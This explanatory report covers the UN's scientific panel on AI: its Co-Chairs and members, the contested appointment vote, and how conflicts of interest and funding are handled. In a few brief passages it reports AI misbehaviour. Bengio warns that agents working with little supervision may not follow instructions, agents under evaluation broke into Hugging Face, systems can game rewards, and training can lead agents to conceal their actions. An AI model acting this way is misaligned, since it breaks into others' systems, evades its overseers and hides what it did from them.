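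Ressa's remarks at the June briefing gave critics something to cite. Bengio told delegates that the panel does not make recommendations. A few minutes later Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, but then said, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies." She ended the round of answers by asking them for courage. The word "recommend" was probably a slip, since she was speaking live, but recommendations are outside the panel's mandate. Ressa seemed aware that her style was different. After using the word "corrupted" to explain how the panel protects its independence, she withdrew it and apologised to her colleagues, saying, "It's a journalist word."

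Her seat on the panel is easy to defend under the resolution's criteria. She is one of 40 members, and the great majority of the others can judge a technical study. A strict reading of "AI expertise" would also put Sonia Livingstone's place in doubt. Bengio's record shows that scientists, like journalists, can have firm opinions. Her role as Co-Chair is more open to question, because governments hear the panel's findings largely through her and Bengio, but the members gave her that role.

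### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio has spent most of his career making AI more capable. He is one of the founders of deep learning, in which networks with many layers learn patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. In a 2003 paper, he and his colleagues trained a network to predict the next word in a text. It learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Today's chatbots use the same basic idea on a much larger scale. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

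His public work has since turned to the dangers of AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer kinds of AI. He is its Co-President and still a professor at the Université de Montréal.

Bengio's main argument to the Assembly was about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Companies want agents because they can automate work, but an agent saves little labour if a person has to check it every five minutes, so the most useful agents are the ones that people supervise least. Scientists do not yet know how to make sure that such agents follow their instructions, so working with little supervision creates both the economic benefit and the risk of losing control. Bengio also said that AI already writes a fast-growing share of the code used to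 develop AI, and that leading companies plan to have their systems design their own successors.

Governments face an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early and waiting for proof. Bengio wants them to prepare for several possible futures, including one in which progress stalls, and to give more weight to risks with very high stakes. He admits that they may then spend effort on dangers that never appear.

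Some governments want a different balance. The Republic of Korea told him that AI governance must be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and India said risks should not be the panel's sole focus. The disagreement is largely about how much weight to give a disastrous outcome before there is much direct evidence for it. The evidence on loss of control, at least, has grown since he spoke, because AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face that summer.

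Few other scientists have Bengio's experience of running an international assessment of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. When the United Kingdom asked how the UN panel would avoid duplicating that work, Ressa answered that the panel had relied on it as an important source. Relying on it saves time, but it also means governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as two independent findings.

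Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, presented the July report as an example of its commitment to "applying scientific rigor for the common good". Canada's delegate thanked the Co-Chairs in June and linked the panel's work to the country's new AI strategy. IDRC, the Canadian funding body, devoted most of its announcement to three African researchers it supports and mentioned Bengio at the end.

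### How the panel elected its Co-Chairs

The members elected Bengio and Ressa at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, 19 days after the panel was appointed. The UN gives the result in its FAQ but not the vote count or the names of any other candidates. Ressa later described the members as "people who didn't know each other really", so her Nobel Prize and Bengio's Turing Award probably helped them win.

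Resolution 79/325 requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. This rule appeared in the second revision of the draft, in June 2025. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the previous draft divided two Co-Chairs and three Vice-Chairs among the five regional groups, which would presumably have given each group one post.

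The final rule requires one Co-Chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, although developing countries are a large majority of UN members. The resolution does not define either category, but Canada clearly counts as developed and the Philippines as developing. The Co-Chairs also meet the resolution's request to consider gender and geography, since they are a man and a woman from different regional groups.

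The panel does not appear to have elected any Vice-Chairs. The United Nations members page lists two Co-Chairs and 38 other members, and neither Co-Chair mentioned a Vice-Chair when explaining the panel's organisation to the Assembly. The resolution permits this because it allows "up to three" Vice-Chairs and sets no minimum.

Africa, Eastern Europe, and Latin America and the Caribbean have no one in the panel's formal leadership. Three Vice-Chairs would be enough to give each region a post. The gap has practical effects because, as Tony Oweke points out in his Council on Foreign Relations article, governments gave the panel no rules of procedure and left its Co-Chairs and Vice-Chairs to work them out. The editorial group has taken on some of the work, but its members are volunteers and the resolution does not require them to come from different regions.

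The Co-Chairs cannot impose a text on the other members. After the drafting, every member could read the whole preliminary report and decide whether to sign off on it. Anyone who refused could have their disagreement recorded at the end of the report, but could not block publication. Bengio said nobody had a disagreement recorded.

Much of the Co-Chairs' influence comes from speaking for the panel. In June, Ressa said that the members felt the pull of governments and of "a heavily industry-funded field" but had "held the line". Ahmed (2026) questions this claim in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging close links between the panel and donors who financed leading AI companies.

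### Tuka Alhanai

Alhanai grew up and studied electrical engineering in Abu Dhabi. She says in NYU Abu Dhabi's *From Code to Cognition* that she had never heard the term "machine learning" before she began her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She was drawn to the idea of using mathematics to approximate the judgement of an expert at a difficult task, such as a doctor making a diagnosis or a person negotiating a deal.

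Her thesis examined whether a computer could detect signs of dementia in speech. Doctors might one day use such a system to find the disease earlier, and recording someone's voice is cheap compared with many medical tests. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Engineering Insight into Mental Health*, Bill Gates used his blog to highlight research she had done with colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study. She has also worked on detecting depression.

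She now leads a laboratory at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. The lab works partly on robots that must infer what a person is trying to do. The researchers give a model a video and ask it which action is taking place or which objects someone is putting together, so that a robot can choose a helpful next step. For instance, a robot might see a half-set table and finish setting it without being told.

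In 2016 Alhanai co-founded Ghamut, a consultancy that helps businesses use machine learning. Its clients include some of the 100 largest American companies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tuka Alhanai* page. The consultancy gives her knowledge of how firms adopt AI that a purely academic career might not, but also a financial interest in their adopting it.

Alhanai is more optimistic about autonomous systems than Bengio. She says the main change in AI is from "systems that wait for instructions to systems that understand intent", and calls the opportunities from robots "enormous". Bengio sees a control problem in much the same development. Both can be right, since a system can be very useful and still misread what someone wants, which would do more harm in a hospital than at a dinner table. Alhanai also calls trust an open question. She brings to the panel experience with the point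 at which a person decides whether to rely on a machine's judgement.

The UAE celebrated Tuka Alhanai's appointment more than the Philippines or Canada celebrated those of their own members. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly Appoints Dr. Tuka Alhanai to Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) quoted an assistant minister and the ambassador to the UN, who spoke of "tremendous pride". It called her "one of two representatives from the Arab region". The other is Mennatallah El-Assady, an Egyptian who works in Switzerland.

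Members serve in a personal capacity, so "representatives" is the wrong word for them, but Alhanai has used similar language. In the ministry's announcement she looked forward to highlighting the UAE's contributions to research, and she told her university, "That there's a representative from the UAE is huge." Her remarks show how easily national pride blurs the distinction, though not that she takes instructions from her government. The UAE also has a lot at stake in AI. The National's *UAE's Tuka Alhanai appointed to UN AI panel* (2026) mentions investments by Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and a planned campus with the United States that would include five gigawatts of data centre capacity.

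Khalifa University (2026) also claimed some credit, since she earned her first degree at the Petroleum Institute, which later became part of Khalifa. In the university's announcement, she told students that careers are "often non-linear".

### Five other members

**Bernhard Schölkopf**, from Germany, became known in the 1990s for kernel methods, a way of finding complex patterns in data that was among the leading approaches to machine learning before deep learning overtook it. He now also works on causal inference, which tries to separate causes from mere correlations. The panel often needs this skill. For example, if pupils who use an AI tutor get better marks, the tutor may have helped them, or richer schools may simply be more likely to buy one. Schölkopf helped to found ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. ELLIS (2026) announced that he and three other members, El-Assady, Anna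 Korhonen and Piotr Sankowski, had joined the panel.

**Jian Wang** founded Alibaba Cloud, the part of the Chinese e-commerce group that rents out computing power, and designed its architecture. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. Few other members have built computing systems on the scale of Alibaba Cloud, and his experience is useful because the panel has to explain why so few countries can train the most advanced models.

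**Balaraman Ravindran** specialises in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers use it to train AI agents, but a system may find a way to earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted. He heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* announced his appointment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists him among its 92 authors, so Bengio is not the panel's only link to it.

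**Vukosi Marivate**, a South African computer scientist, works on technology for African languages, which have far less digital text for training AI than English does. He co-founded the company Lelapa AI, a yearly gathering of African researchers called the Deep Learning Indaba, and the Masakhane research community, which builds language tools by and for Africans. He told IDRC that he would share "experiences and perspectives from across the African continent".

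**Mark Coeckelbergh**, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote the textbook *AI Ethics* and has argued in another book that AI undermines democracy, a conclusion similar to the one Ressa reached through very different work. The panel must not prescribe policy, and a philosopher can help it notice when a phrase such as "acceptable risk" can look like a scientific finding but is partly a judgement about what people should have to put up with.

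## Why was the list put to a vote, and how did states vote?

The United States asked for the vote because it objected to the panel's existence and to how the UN had chosen its members. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted no. Ukraine abstained because it objected to one nominee, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, and states could vote only on the list as a whole.

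### From consensus to a recorded vote

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which its records list as "Adopted without vote". A text passes this way when no delegation asks for a vote. Governments that dislike parts of a text can still let it through, so the consensus did not mean that all 193 states wanted the panel.

The United States could have asked for a vote then, as it did at the same meeting on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to the UN press summary, it cast the only vote against that text, with 114 states in favour and 19 abstaining. Fear of isolation therefore probably does not explain why it let the panel be approved without a vote. The summary includes no American statement on the panel, so the reason is unclear.

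American officials were attacking UN work on AI within a month. In late September, around the launch of the Global Dialogue, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. In a statement on military AI dated 27 October, the United States (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The open call was still running then, so the choice of members cannot have caused the American opposition, although it may have added to it.

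This was a change from earlier US policy. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS, traces American support for international work on AI back to 2019, during Donald Trump's first term. The United States helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and, under President Biden, led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

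Any delegation can ask the Assembly for a recorded vote, which makes each state's choice public. Without such a request, the Assembly could have appointed the panel by consensus. At the start of the same meeting, it had appointed a Mexican and an American that way to the Joint Inspection Unit, a UN oversight body. The United States contested the panel's appointment after accepting those two.

Guterres had submitted a single list, so delegates could not reject an individual nominee. The meeting also left no time for a long debate about individuals. It lasted 41 minutes, including other business, according to the webcast entry in the United Nations' *Assemblée générale* (2026).

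### The result

| Choice | States | Share of the 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 117 | 61% |
| Against | 2 (Paraguay, United States) | 1% |
| Abstained | 2 (Tunisia, Ukraine) | 1% |
| No vote recorded | 72 | 37% |

Under the Assembly's rules, only yes and no votes count towards the result, so the list won with more than 98% of the votes that counted. Newsday (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it, as did Russia and China.

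The 72 states in the last row are the UN's 193 members minus the 121 that recorded a choice. Their not voting doesn't show that they opposed the list. A government that wanted to show its doubts could abstain, as Tunisia and Ukraine did, and delegations also miss votes for ordinary reasons, such as a small staff or a clash with another meeting.

Some states may not have been allowed to vote. A member loses its vote when its unpaid UN contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to get below that limit. The UN press summary does not show how many other states were still above it.

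Many of the 72 belonged to a bloc that supported the list. Shortly before the vote, the Group of 77 and China had told the Assembly that it supported Guterres's recommendation. The Group has 134 members, which leaves about 60 UN member states outside it. Even if none of those 60 had voted yes, at least a dozen of the 72 would have been Group members. The real number must be much higher, because many American allies outside the Group voted yes.

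Governments that did not vote cannot be counted as supporting the list. About three in five voted for it, and very few were prepared to oppose it in public.

### What the United States objected to

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission to the UN, presented the American position. The UN press summary and Newsday quote different parts of her speech, and only Newsday includes her complaint about the selection.

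Most of her statement was about whether the panel should exist. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She added that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate".

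This describes a much more powerful body than the one the Assembly created. The panel cannot regulate anything, and the Dialogue does not make binding rules. Under Article 13 of the UN Charter, the Assembly is also supposed to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters, and a yearly review of AI research fits that description well. One of the panel's seven working groups covers human rights, which is among the missions Lovelace wanted the UN to focus on.

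Her worry has more basis in what some of the panel's supporters want from it. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", according to UN Transcripts. Even after Bengio had ruled these out, China's delegate hoped for "pragmatic recommendations for AI development", and Kenya and the Philippines said they looked forward to recommendations too. If the members met these requests, the panel would move closer to the role the United States objects to.

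Lovelace also said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian governments might influence them and use them to promote "controlled surveillance societies". This too was an objection to the UN's role in AI, and in the published quotations she does not connect it to any of the 40 nominees.

Influence over the panel's reports is a more realistic concern than a loss of authority. The list included two Chinese nationals and one Russian, too few to control the reports, and no member has a veto. But the members look for wording that most of them can accept, so a small, determined group might still get a passage on state surveillance softened. Members who want to protect a company or a Western government might do the same.

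Only one of the reported objections was about how the panel was selected. Lovelace said the Trump administration was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the panel was chosen. Of the American complaints, this one has the best evidence, since the UN had disclosed so little about the review. Newsday does not report what information the United States wanted, or whether Lovelace thought any nominee was unqualified. The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass in August, even though the text did not require the UN to publish more.

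Developing countries had also asked for openness. In its statement that day, the Group of 77 said it had always wanted a "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" selection. It credited Guterres with trying to achieve broad geographical representation but did not say whether the process had been transparent.

The United States would probably have voted no even if the selection had been more open. Lovelace objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which might suggest that Washington could accept a different version. But publishing the reviewers' names would have dealt only with the complaint about transparency, and the US government also thinks the UN should leave AI governance alone.

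As an alternative, Lovelace proposed cooperation among "like-minded nations" that want to develop AI according to shared values. Many of the obvious candidates for such a group disagreed with her, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and the Republic of Korea, which all joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel.

### Ukraine's objection to Andrei Neznamov

Ukraine supported the panel, but its representative expressed "serious reservations" about Neznamov. He said Neznamov's close links with various Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The bank is presumably Sberbank, where Neznamov works.

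These links did not disqualify Neznamov under resolution 79/325. Other members also work for state institutions. Qinghua Lu, for example, is at Australia's national science agency, and no delegation is reported to have objected to her. Ukraine surely treated Neznamov differently because his links are to the state that invaded it.

Countries could also have objected to Neznamov on commercial grounds. Sberbank develops its own AI models, so it has a financial interest in what governments read about AI, as do Google and Meta, which also employ members of the panel. This argument does not appear in the press summary. It would have been easier for other countries to support because it does not depend on their view of the war, but it would also have applied to several other nominees.

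No voting option matched Ukraine's position. A yes vote would have endorsed Neznamov, and a no vote would have meant siding with the United States against a panel that Ukraine wanted. Ukraine abstained and joined the EU's statement, which Cyprus delivered for the 27 EU members and 15 other countries. None of the other 41 countries behind that statement abstained or voted against the list.

The objection had no formal effect, and Neznamov became a member with the other 39 nominees.

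### Paraguay and Tunisia

Neither the UN press summary nor Newsday explains why Paraguay voted no or Tunisia abstained, and searches found no public explanation from either government. Both countries belong to the Group of 77 and China, so they broke with their bloc's position. Tunisia also belongs to the Arab Group, which welcomed the panel's establishment at the June briefing.

A bloc's statement does not bind its members when they vote. Paraguay may have wanted to support the United States for reasons mostly unrelated to AI, but this is a guess. Tunisia's abstention is even harder to interpret, because it could reflect doubts about the panel, about someone on the list or about the decision to hold a vote. None of the four states that voted no or abstained spoke in its own name at the June briefing, where they could have explained themselves or questioned the Co-Chairs.

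### How other states replied

The Group of 77 and China regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". Uruguay, speaking for the Group, said that developing countries needed impartial scientific guidance to build up their own technology and design national policies. The Group also wanted international frameworks for AI to respect national sovereignty, and hoped that a UN panel would make its members less dependent on technology and expertise from elsewhere. Lovelace had also appealed to sovereignty, beginning her objection with the words "With sovereignty in mind", but the United States saw it as a reason to keep the UN out of AI governance.

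Mexico regretted that the United States had requested a vote "on the list as a whole". Its representative did not explain the phrase, but the vote put all 40 nominees in question, although Neznamov is the only one a state is reported to have criticised by name. Mexico also came closest to answering the American complaint about transparency, by praising the care behind the selection. It welcomed the range of "levels of technological development represented" on the panel, one of the criteria in the resolution. This was only a partial answer, because a closed process can also produce a balanced list.

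The UN's summary includes no response from China to the remark about authoritarian regimes. China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran made a similar request. CSIS says China's support for a strong UN role in AI is consistent with its earlier positions, while the US has changed its position.

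Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways that require "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". This was the most direct disagreement with Lovelace, but it may also have confirmed her suspicion that supporters saw the panel as a step towards global rules.

The European Union and the United Kingdom were more concerned with how the panel would work after the vote. The EU called on the members to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it considered essential to the panel's legitimacy. In June, in its *EU Statement* (2026), the EU asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest when many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or "national research institutes". That wording is broad enough to cover members with links to a state, so the EU could raise part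 of Ukraine's concern without singling out Neznamov.

The British representative urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. Without published procedures, outsiders could not know how the panel reached a conclusion. The members could do this without another Assembly vote, and it would also help them answer accusations that a government or company had influenced a report.

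The United Kingdom followed up in June, asking whether the panel would publish its methodology and how panelists and non-panelists had divided the drafting. The Co-Chairs described the working groups and the final sign-off, but the transcript contains no answer about whether the methodology would be published. In July, after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues wrote that it still didn't resolve how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated".

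## What does serving in a personal capacity require, and how are conflicts of interest handled?

Panel members may not act on instructions from a government or an employer, but they can keep their jobs, including jobs at AI companies. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies. Members must disclose any conflicts of interest when they apply and throughout their three-year term. The UN does not appear to have published any of these disclosures, or any rules for dealing with a member who has a conflict.

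### Whom the members answer to

Resolution 79/325 does not define "personal capacity". When Guterres announced the list, he explained that members would serve independently of any government, company or institution, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Bengio went a little further in June and told the General Assembly that the panel was independent of "even the UN itself".

Panel members speak only for themselves, unlike diplomats, who speak for their state, follow instructions from their capital and have to defend a new position if their government adopts one. Governments may nominate experts, but the resolution gives neither governments nor employers the power to recall a member whose conclusions they dislike.

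The UN's open call barred only UN employees, so members can keep their other work. Because the position is unpaid, requiring them to quit their jobs would have restricted the panel largely to retired or wealthy people.

In June the EU told the Co-Chairs that serving in a personal capacity should mean, in practice, that organisations affiliated with members do not take part in or have access to the panel's internal deliberations. On that view, a member could not send a draft chapter to their company's lawyers for comments. Ressa replied that the panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could attend its meetings and see its documents, according to UN Transcripts. She called serving in a personal capacity "a condition of sitting on the panel".

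A breach of this condition would be hard to detect, though. Suppose a member asks colleagues to delete a sentence that criticises the member's employer. The request breaks the condition if the employer told them to make it, but it is part of their job if they think the sentence is wrong. The other 39 members may not be able to tell which is the case.

The condition also doesn't cover what a member stands to gain. A member who owns shares in an AI company may act without instructions from anyone and still prefer findings that help its business. The disclosure rule is meant to address this.

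### What members have to disclose

Paragraph 2 of the UN General Assembly resolution requires "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest". These could include financial, professional and personal interests "that may affect impartiality or independence". Shares, a consulting contract or a close relative who runs an AI company would probably all count. Candidates had to disclose these interests in their nomination, and members must keep disclosing them "on an ongoing basis", so a member who starts advising a company in 2027 would have to report it.

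Disclosing conflicts of interest was nearly voluntary for candidates. The second revision of the UN General Assembly draft, of 4 June 2025, only "encourages" them to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". By 24 June, the third revision, on the website of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, "requires" disclosure but refers less precisely to "all conflicts of interest".

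That was a good trade, because a voluntary rule is most likely to miss people who have something to hide. The final wording still covers potential conflicts, because it includes interests that "may" affect impartiality. But it less clearly covers perceived conflicts, which would make a reasonable outsider doubt a member's judgement even if the member is unaffected. For example, it may not cover a professor if several of her former students lead a company's research but she has no financial link to the company.

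Candidates also have to decide for themselves what counts as a conflict of interest, because the resolution calls for them to disclose conflicts, not a full list of interests that someone else could check. A researcher who believes that a company grant has never influenced her might leave it out. The UN may have asked for more on its application form, but the resolution does not require it to.

The paragraph also does not specify who receives the disclosures, who assesses them or whether the public can see them. Paragraph 11 calls for donors' voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", but the text has no similar wording for members' interests.

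In February 2025, the digital rights organisation Access Now asked the UN to publish the membership criteria, "including rules regarding conflict of interest", in its *Submission on Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN published the criteria, and the resolution made disclosure compulsory, but disclosure is only the first part of a conflict-of-interest policy.

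### Which members have ties to companies?

Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the 40 members have their main job at a big American technology company. He does not name them, but they appear to be Joëlle Barral, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, Maximilian Nickel and Silvio Savarese, based on the biographies on the United Nations members page. At least seven other members run, work for or have founded a company in AI or a related business.

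| Member | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |
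| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Tuka Alhanai | Ghamut | Founding partner |
| Vukosi Marivate | Lelapa AI | Co-founder |
| Piotr Sankowski | MIM Solutions | Co-founder |
| Jian Wang | Alibaba Cloud | Founder, now director of a research institute |

These 11 people make up more than a quarter of the panel. The table leaves out Ressa's news company, Rappler, and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero.

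The four employees' situations are quite different. Nickel leads research at Meta on alignment and the democratic governance of frontier AI, questions that the panel also has to assess. Savarese specialises in AI agents, which the panel considers a major change for governance. Barral is senior director for research and engineering, according to *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Tadesse seems furthest from his employer's commercial products, since his laboratory works with governments, non-profits and universities, but Microsoft still pays his salary.

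Neznamov, whose institutional links Ukraine objected to in February, is also scientific lead for AI governance at the AI Research Institute. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

Founders may have more at stake than employees. A UN report is unlikely to change what Google pays a research director, but a favourable paragraph about a new technique could help a small company selling that technique attract investors. The biographies do not show which founders still own shares, so it is unclear how many have such an interest.

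The biographies also leave out research grants, consulting work and free computing time. Oweke points out that industry funds much of AI research, which encourages work on commercial uses at the expense of research on AI's effects on society. A professor listed only under a university may therefore depend on a company for much of her laboratory's budget. The members' declarations should contain this information, which is a good reason to want to see them.

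### Should people from AI companies be on the panel?

The strongest reason to include company researchers is that they know things other researchers don't. Before the panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that scientific rigour calls for an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, but that this excludes the most current information, which companies keep to themselves. Even without revealing confidential data, company researchers can warn other panel members that a published result is out of date, or explain why a safety test is easier to pass than it looks.

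Excluding them fairly would also be hard. A ban on every financial link to industry could rule out many of the best machine learning specialists. Banning only employees would keep out Tadesse but admit a professor who earns more from consulting than from teaching. Readers can also take an employer into account, because that interest is visible.

The first objection is that members may favour their employers without being told to. Most will probably want to continue their careers after their term ends in 2029, and an employee can usually guess which findings would be unwelcome at work. Oweke notes that some of the companies involved have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Someone used to that environment might choose milder wording without noticing.

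*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), takes a harder line, though it concerns the EU's panel under the AI Act. It argues that AI companies have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly, so the European Commission cannot hope to "actively manage" the panel's conflicts. Conflicts matter more on that panel than on the UN's, but if ICCL is right about academia, removing four company employees from the UN panel would leave most of the problem in place.

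Conflicts can also damage a report that contains no bias. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine the work of a fully competent panel.

Several states raised this concern at the June briefing, though none asked for a member to leave. Pakistan wanted "appropriate safeguards" because large technology companies play a big part in AI research. Uganda said the panel must remain "unswayed by competing national or commercial monopolies", and France asked for the panel to be independent from considerations of power and money. The Group of 77 and China asked how the panel would include regional perspectives while avoiding conflicts of interest.

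Companies can influence the panel through its evidence as well as its members. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who criticised the preliminary report, point out that the panel warns about developers testing the safety of their own systems. Yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The panel can't avoid this entirely, since nobody else has the same access to the most advanced models. But it could state beside each figure who produced it and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

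On balance, having four company employees among 40 members is reasonable for a body with no regulatory power. It would be much less reasonable if they could draft findings about their own employers. Whether they can do so depends on how the panel acts on members' conflict-of-interest disclosures.

### What happens after a disclosure?

Disclosure has little effect unless someone acts on it. Someone other than the member usually decides whether the interest is serious. If it is, the member might have to sell shares, avoid certain topics or leave the body. The most common intermediate measure is recusal, which means stepping aside from a discussion or decision in which the member has an interest.

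If a member worked for a company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, full recusal would keep her out of the panel's discussion of them, even if she knew more about the subject than anyone else there. A milder rule could let her answer technical questions but not write the paragraph or help decide on its wording. The milder rule would often suit this panel better, because it has only one or two specialists in some fields.

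It is not clear which rules the panel uses. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, a blog post about overlapping expert roles, Kahl (2026) writes that the UN's declarations were assessed before nomination and that measures including recusal were agreed where necessary. He presents this as good practice. The UN's FAQ mentions only disclosure and personal capacity as safeguards for impartiality.

Ressa gave the fullest public answer at the June briefing, after the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice. She distinguished between "interest and interference". She said it was natural and healthy for governments, companies and civil society groups to take an interest in the panel. The panel guarded against interference through ongoing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and restricted access to meetings and documents. When members worried about undue influence,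 they raised it with one another.

She did not mention recusal, or anyone outside the panel who reviews the disclosures. Asking members to watch each other has some value, because they know the field and can read every draft. But they also have to work together for three years, and accusing a colleague of bias is unpleasant. A written rule on when members must step aside would make this easier.

Later in the meeting, Ressa returned to independence, partly in reply to Pakistan. This time she cited the panel's mix of disciplines, genders and regions, its members' service as individuals, and its collective drafting, in which anyone can challenge the language or add evidence. She also promised continued contact with every region. These arrangements make it difficult for one member to dominate. They protect less against an interest that many members share, such as a need for research money from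 industry, because a group with similar incentives may not notice its own bias.

Public documents give few details. When the preliminary report came out, the main menu of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI website had headings for the report, the members, a timeline, the FAQ and resources, but none for declarations or procedures. A week later, Tucker and colleagues wrote that there were no declarations of individual members' interests. The panel may well have internal rules. As Kahl says of a British case, "a confidential assessment is not a missing one", but outsiders cannot judge the quality of a confidential assessment.

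Conflicts of interest matter for the panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI incident, because four members work for companies that compete with or do business with OpenAI. The UN does not appear to have disclosed whether any of them stepped aside. In its announcement, the panel still criticized the industry, concluding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. The second finding concerns methods used well beyond OpenAI, so it does not look like an attempt to protect the members' employers or to single out a rival.

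### Who pays for the panel?

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ends with information on donors and the secretariat, according to its contents list. Tucker and colleagues list the donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. The fund's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

They argue that readers can learn very little from the donors' names alone, because the panel gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from support in kind, such as staff or meeting rooms. They stress that this is not evidence of "capture", meaning that the donors control the panel. But readers can't tell whether a donor paid for a few plane tickets or for most of the panel's work, which would give the donor very different kinds of influence.

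The resolution arguably calls for publishing more than contributors' names, because a contribution is usually a sum of money or a service. The UN could reply that it has made the contributions public by acknowledging them. A short table of amounts and purposes would settle the matter and should be easy to produce.

Tucker and colleagues also see an awkward contrast between the panel's message and its funding. The report warns that a few rich countries and companies hold too much power over AI, while three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for the panel. This is fair, but an easy alternative is hard to see. The UN is short of money, and the poorer states that would benefit most from the panel are the least able to finance it. Refusing these donations might have meant no meeting in Madrid and less travel support for members from developing countries.

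The researchers propose pooled funding instead. Donors would pay into a common fund without choosing what their money is for, so nobody could link one government's support to one report. However, some donors might give less if they could not choose a project. The researchers also want a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because ODET has its own policy goals. The UN's assurance that the secretariat does not direct the science partly addresses this concern, but a published rule would be stronger.

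Tech Policy Press, the website that carried their article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network and says so in a note below the text. Readers can see from the note that the grant did not prevent criticism of a project with the same funder.

### How other scientific bodies handle declarations

Declarations of interest are standard in international scientific committees, but some committees make much more of them public than others. Tucker and colleagues compare the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU; the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency; and the IPCC. The EU's scientific panel on AI is a useful fourth example.

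| Body | Who can see members' interests | Review or sanction |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database of individual forms | Not covered in the comparison |
| WHO | The agency discloses interests before meetings and reports | Not covered in the comparison |
| IPCC | Individual disclosures stay confidential | A standing committee reviews them |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Anyone, through published declarations | The AI Office can dismiss an expert |
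| UN panel on AI | No published declarations | No published procedure |

The Umeå researchers want the UN panel to follow the medicines agency and publish an itemised declaration for each member. They argue that the panel also needs a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on recusal. They want author teams to be balanced so that people with similar interests do not write a section together.

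A committee to check declarations of interests seems more urgent than a database of them. Experts at the medicines agency help decide whether a company may sell a particular drug, so a hidden payment could directly affect a profitable decision. The AI panel's work is closer to that of the IPCC, where a committee checks the confidential declarations. Without such a committee, journalists and rival companies would have to work out from the database which interests matter.

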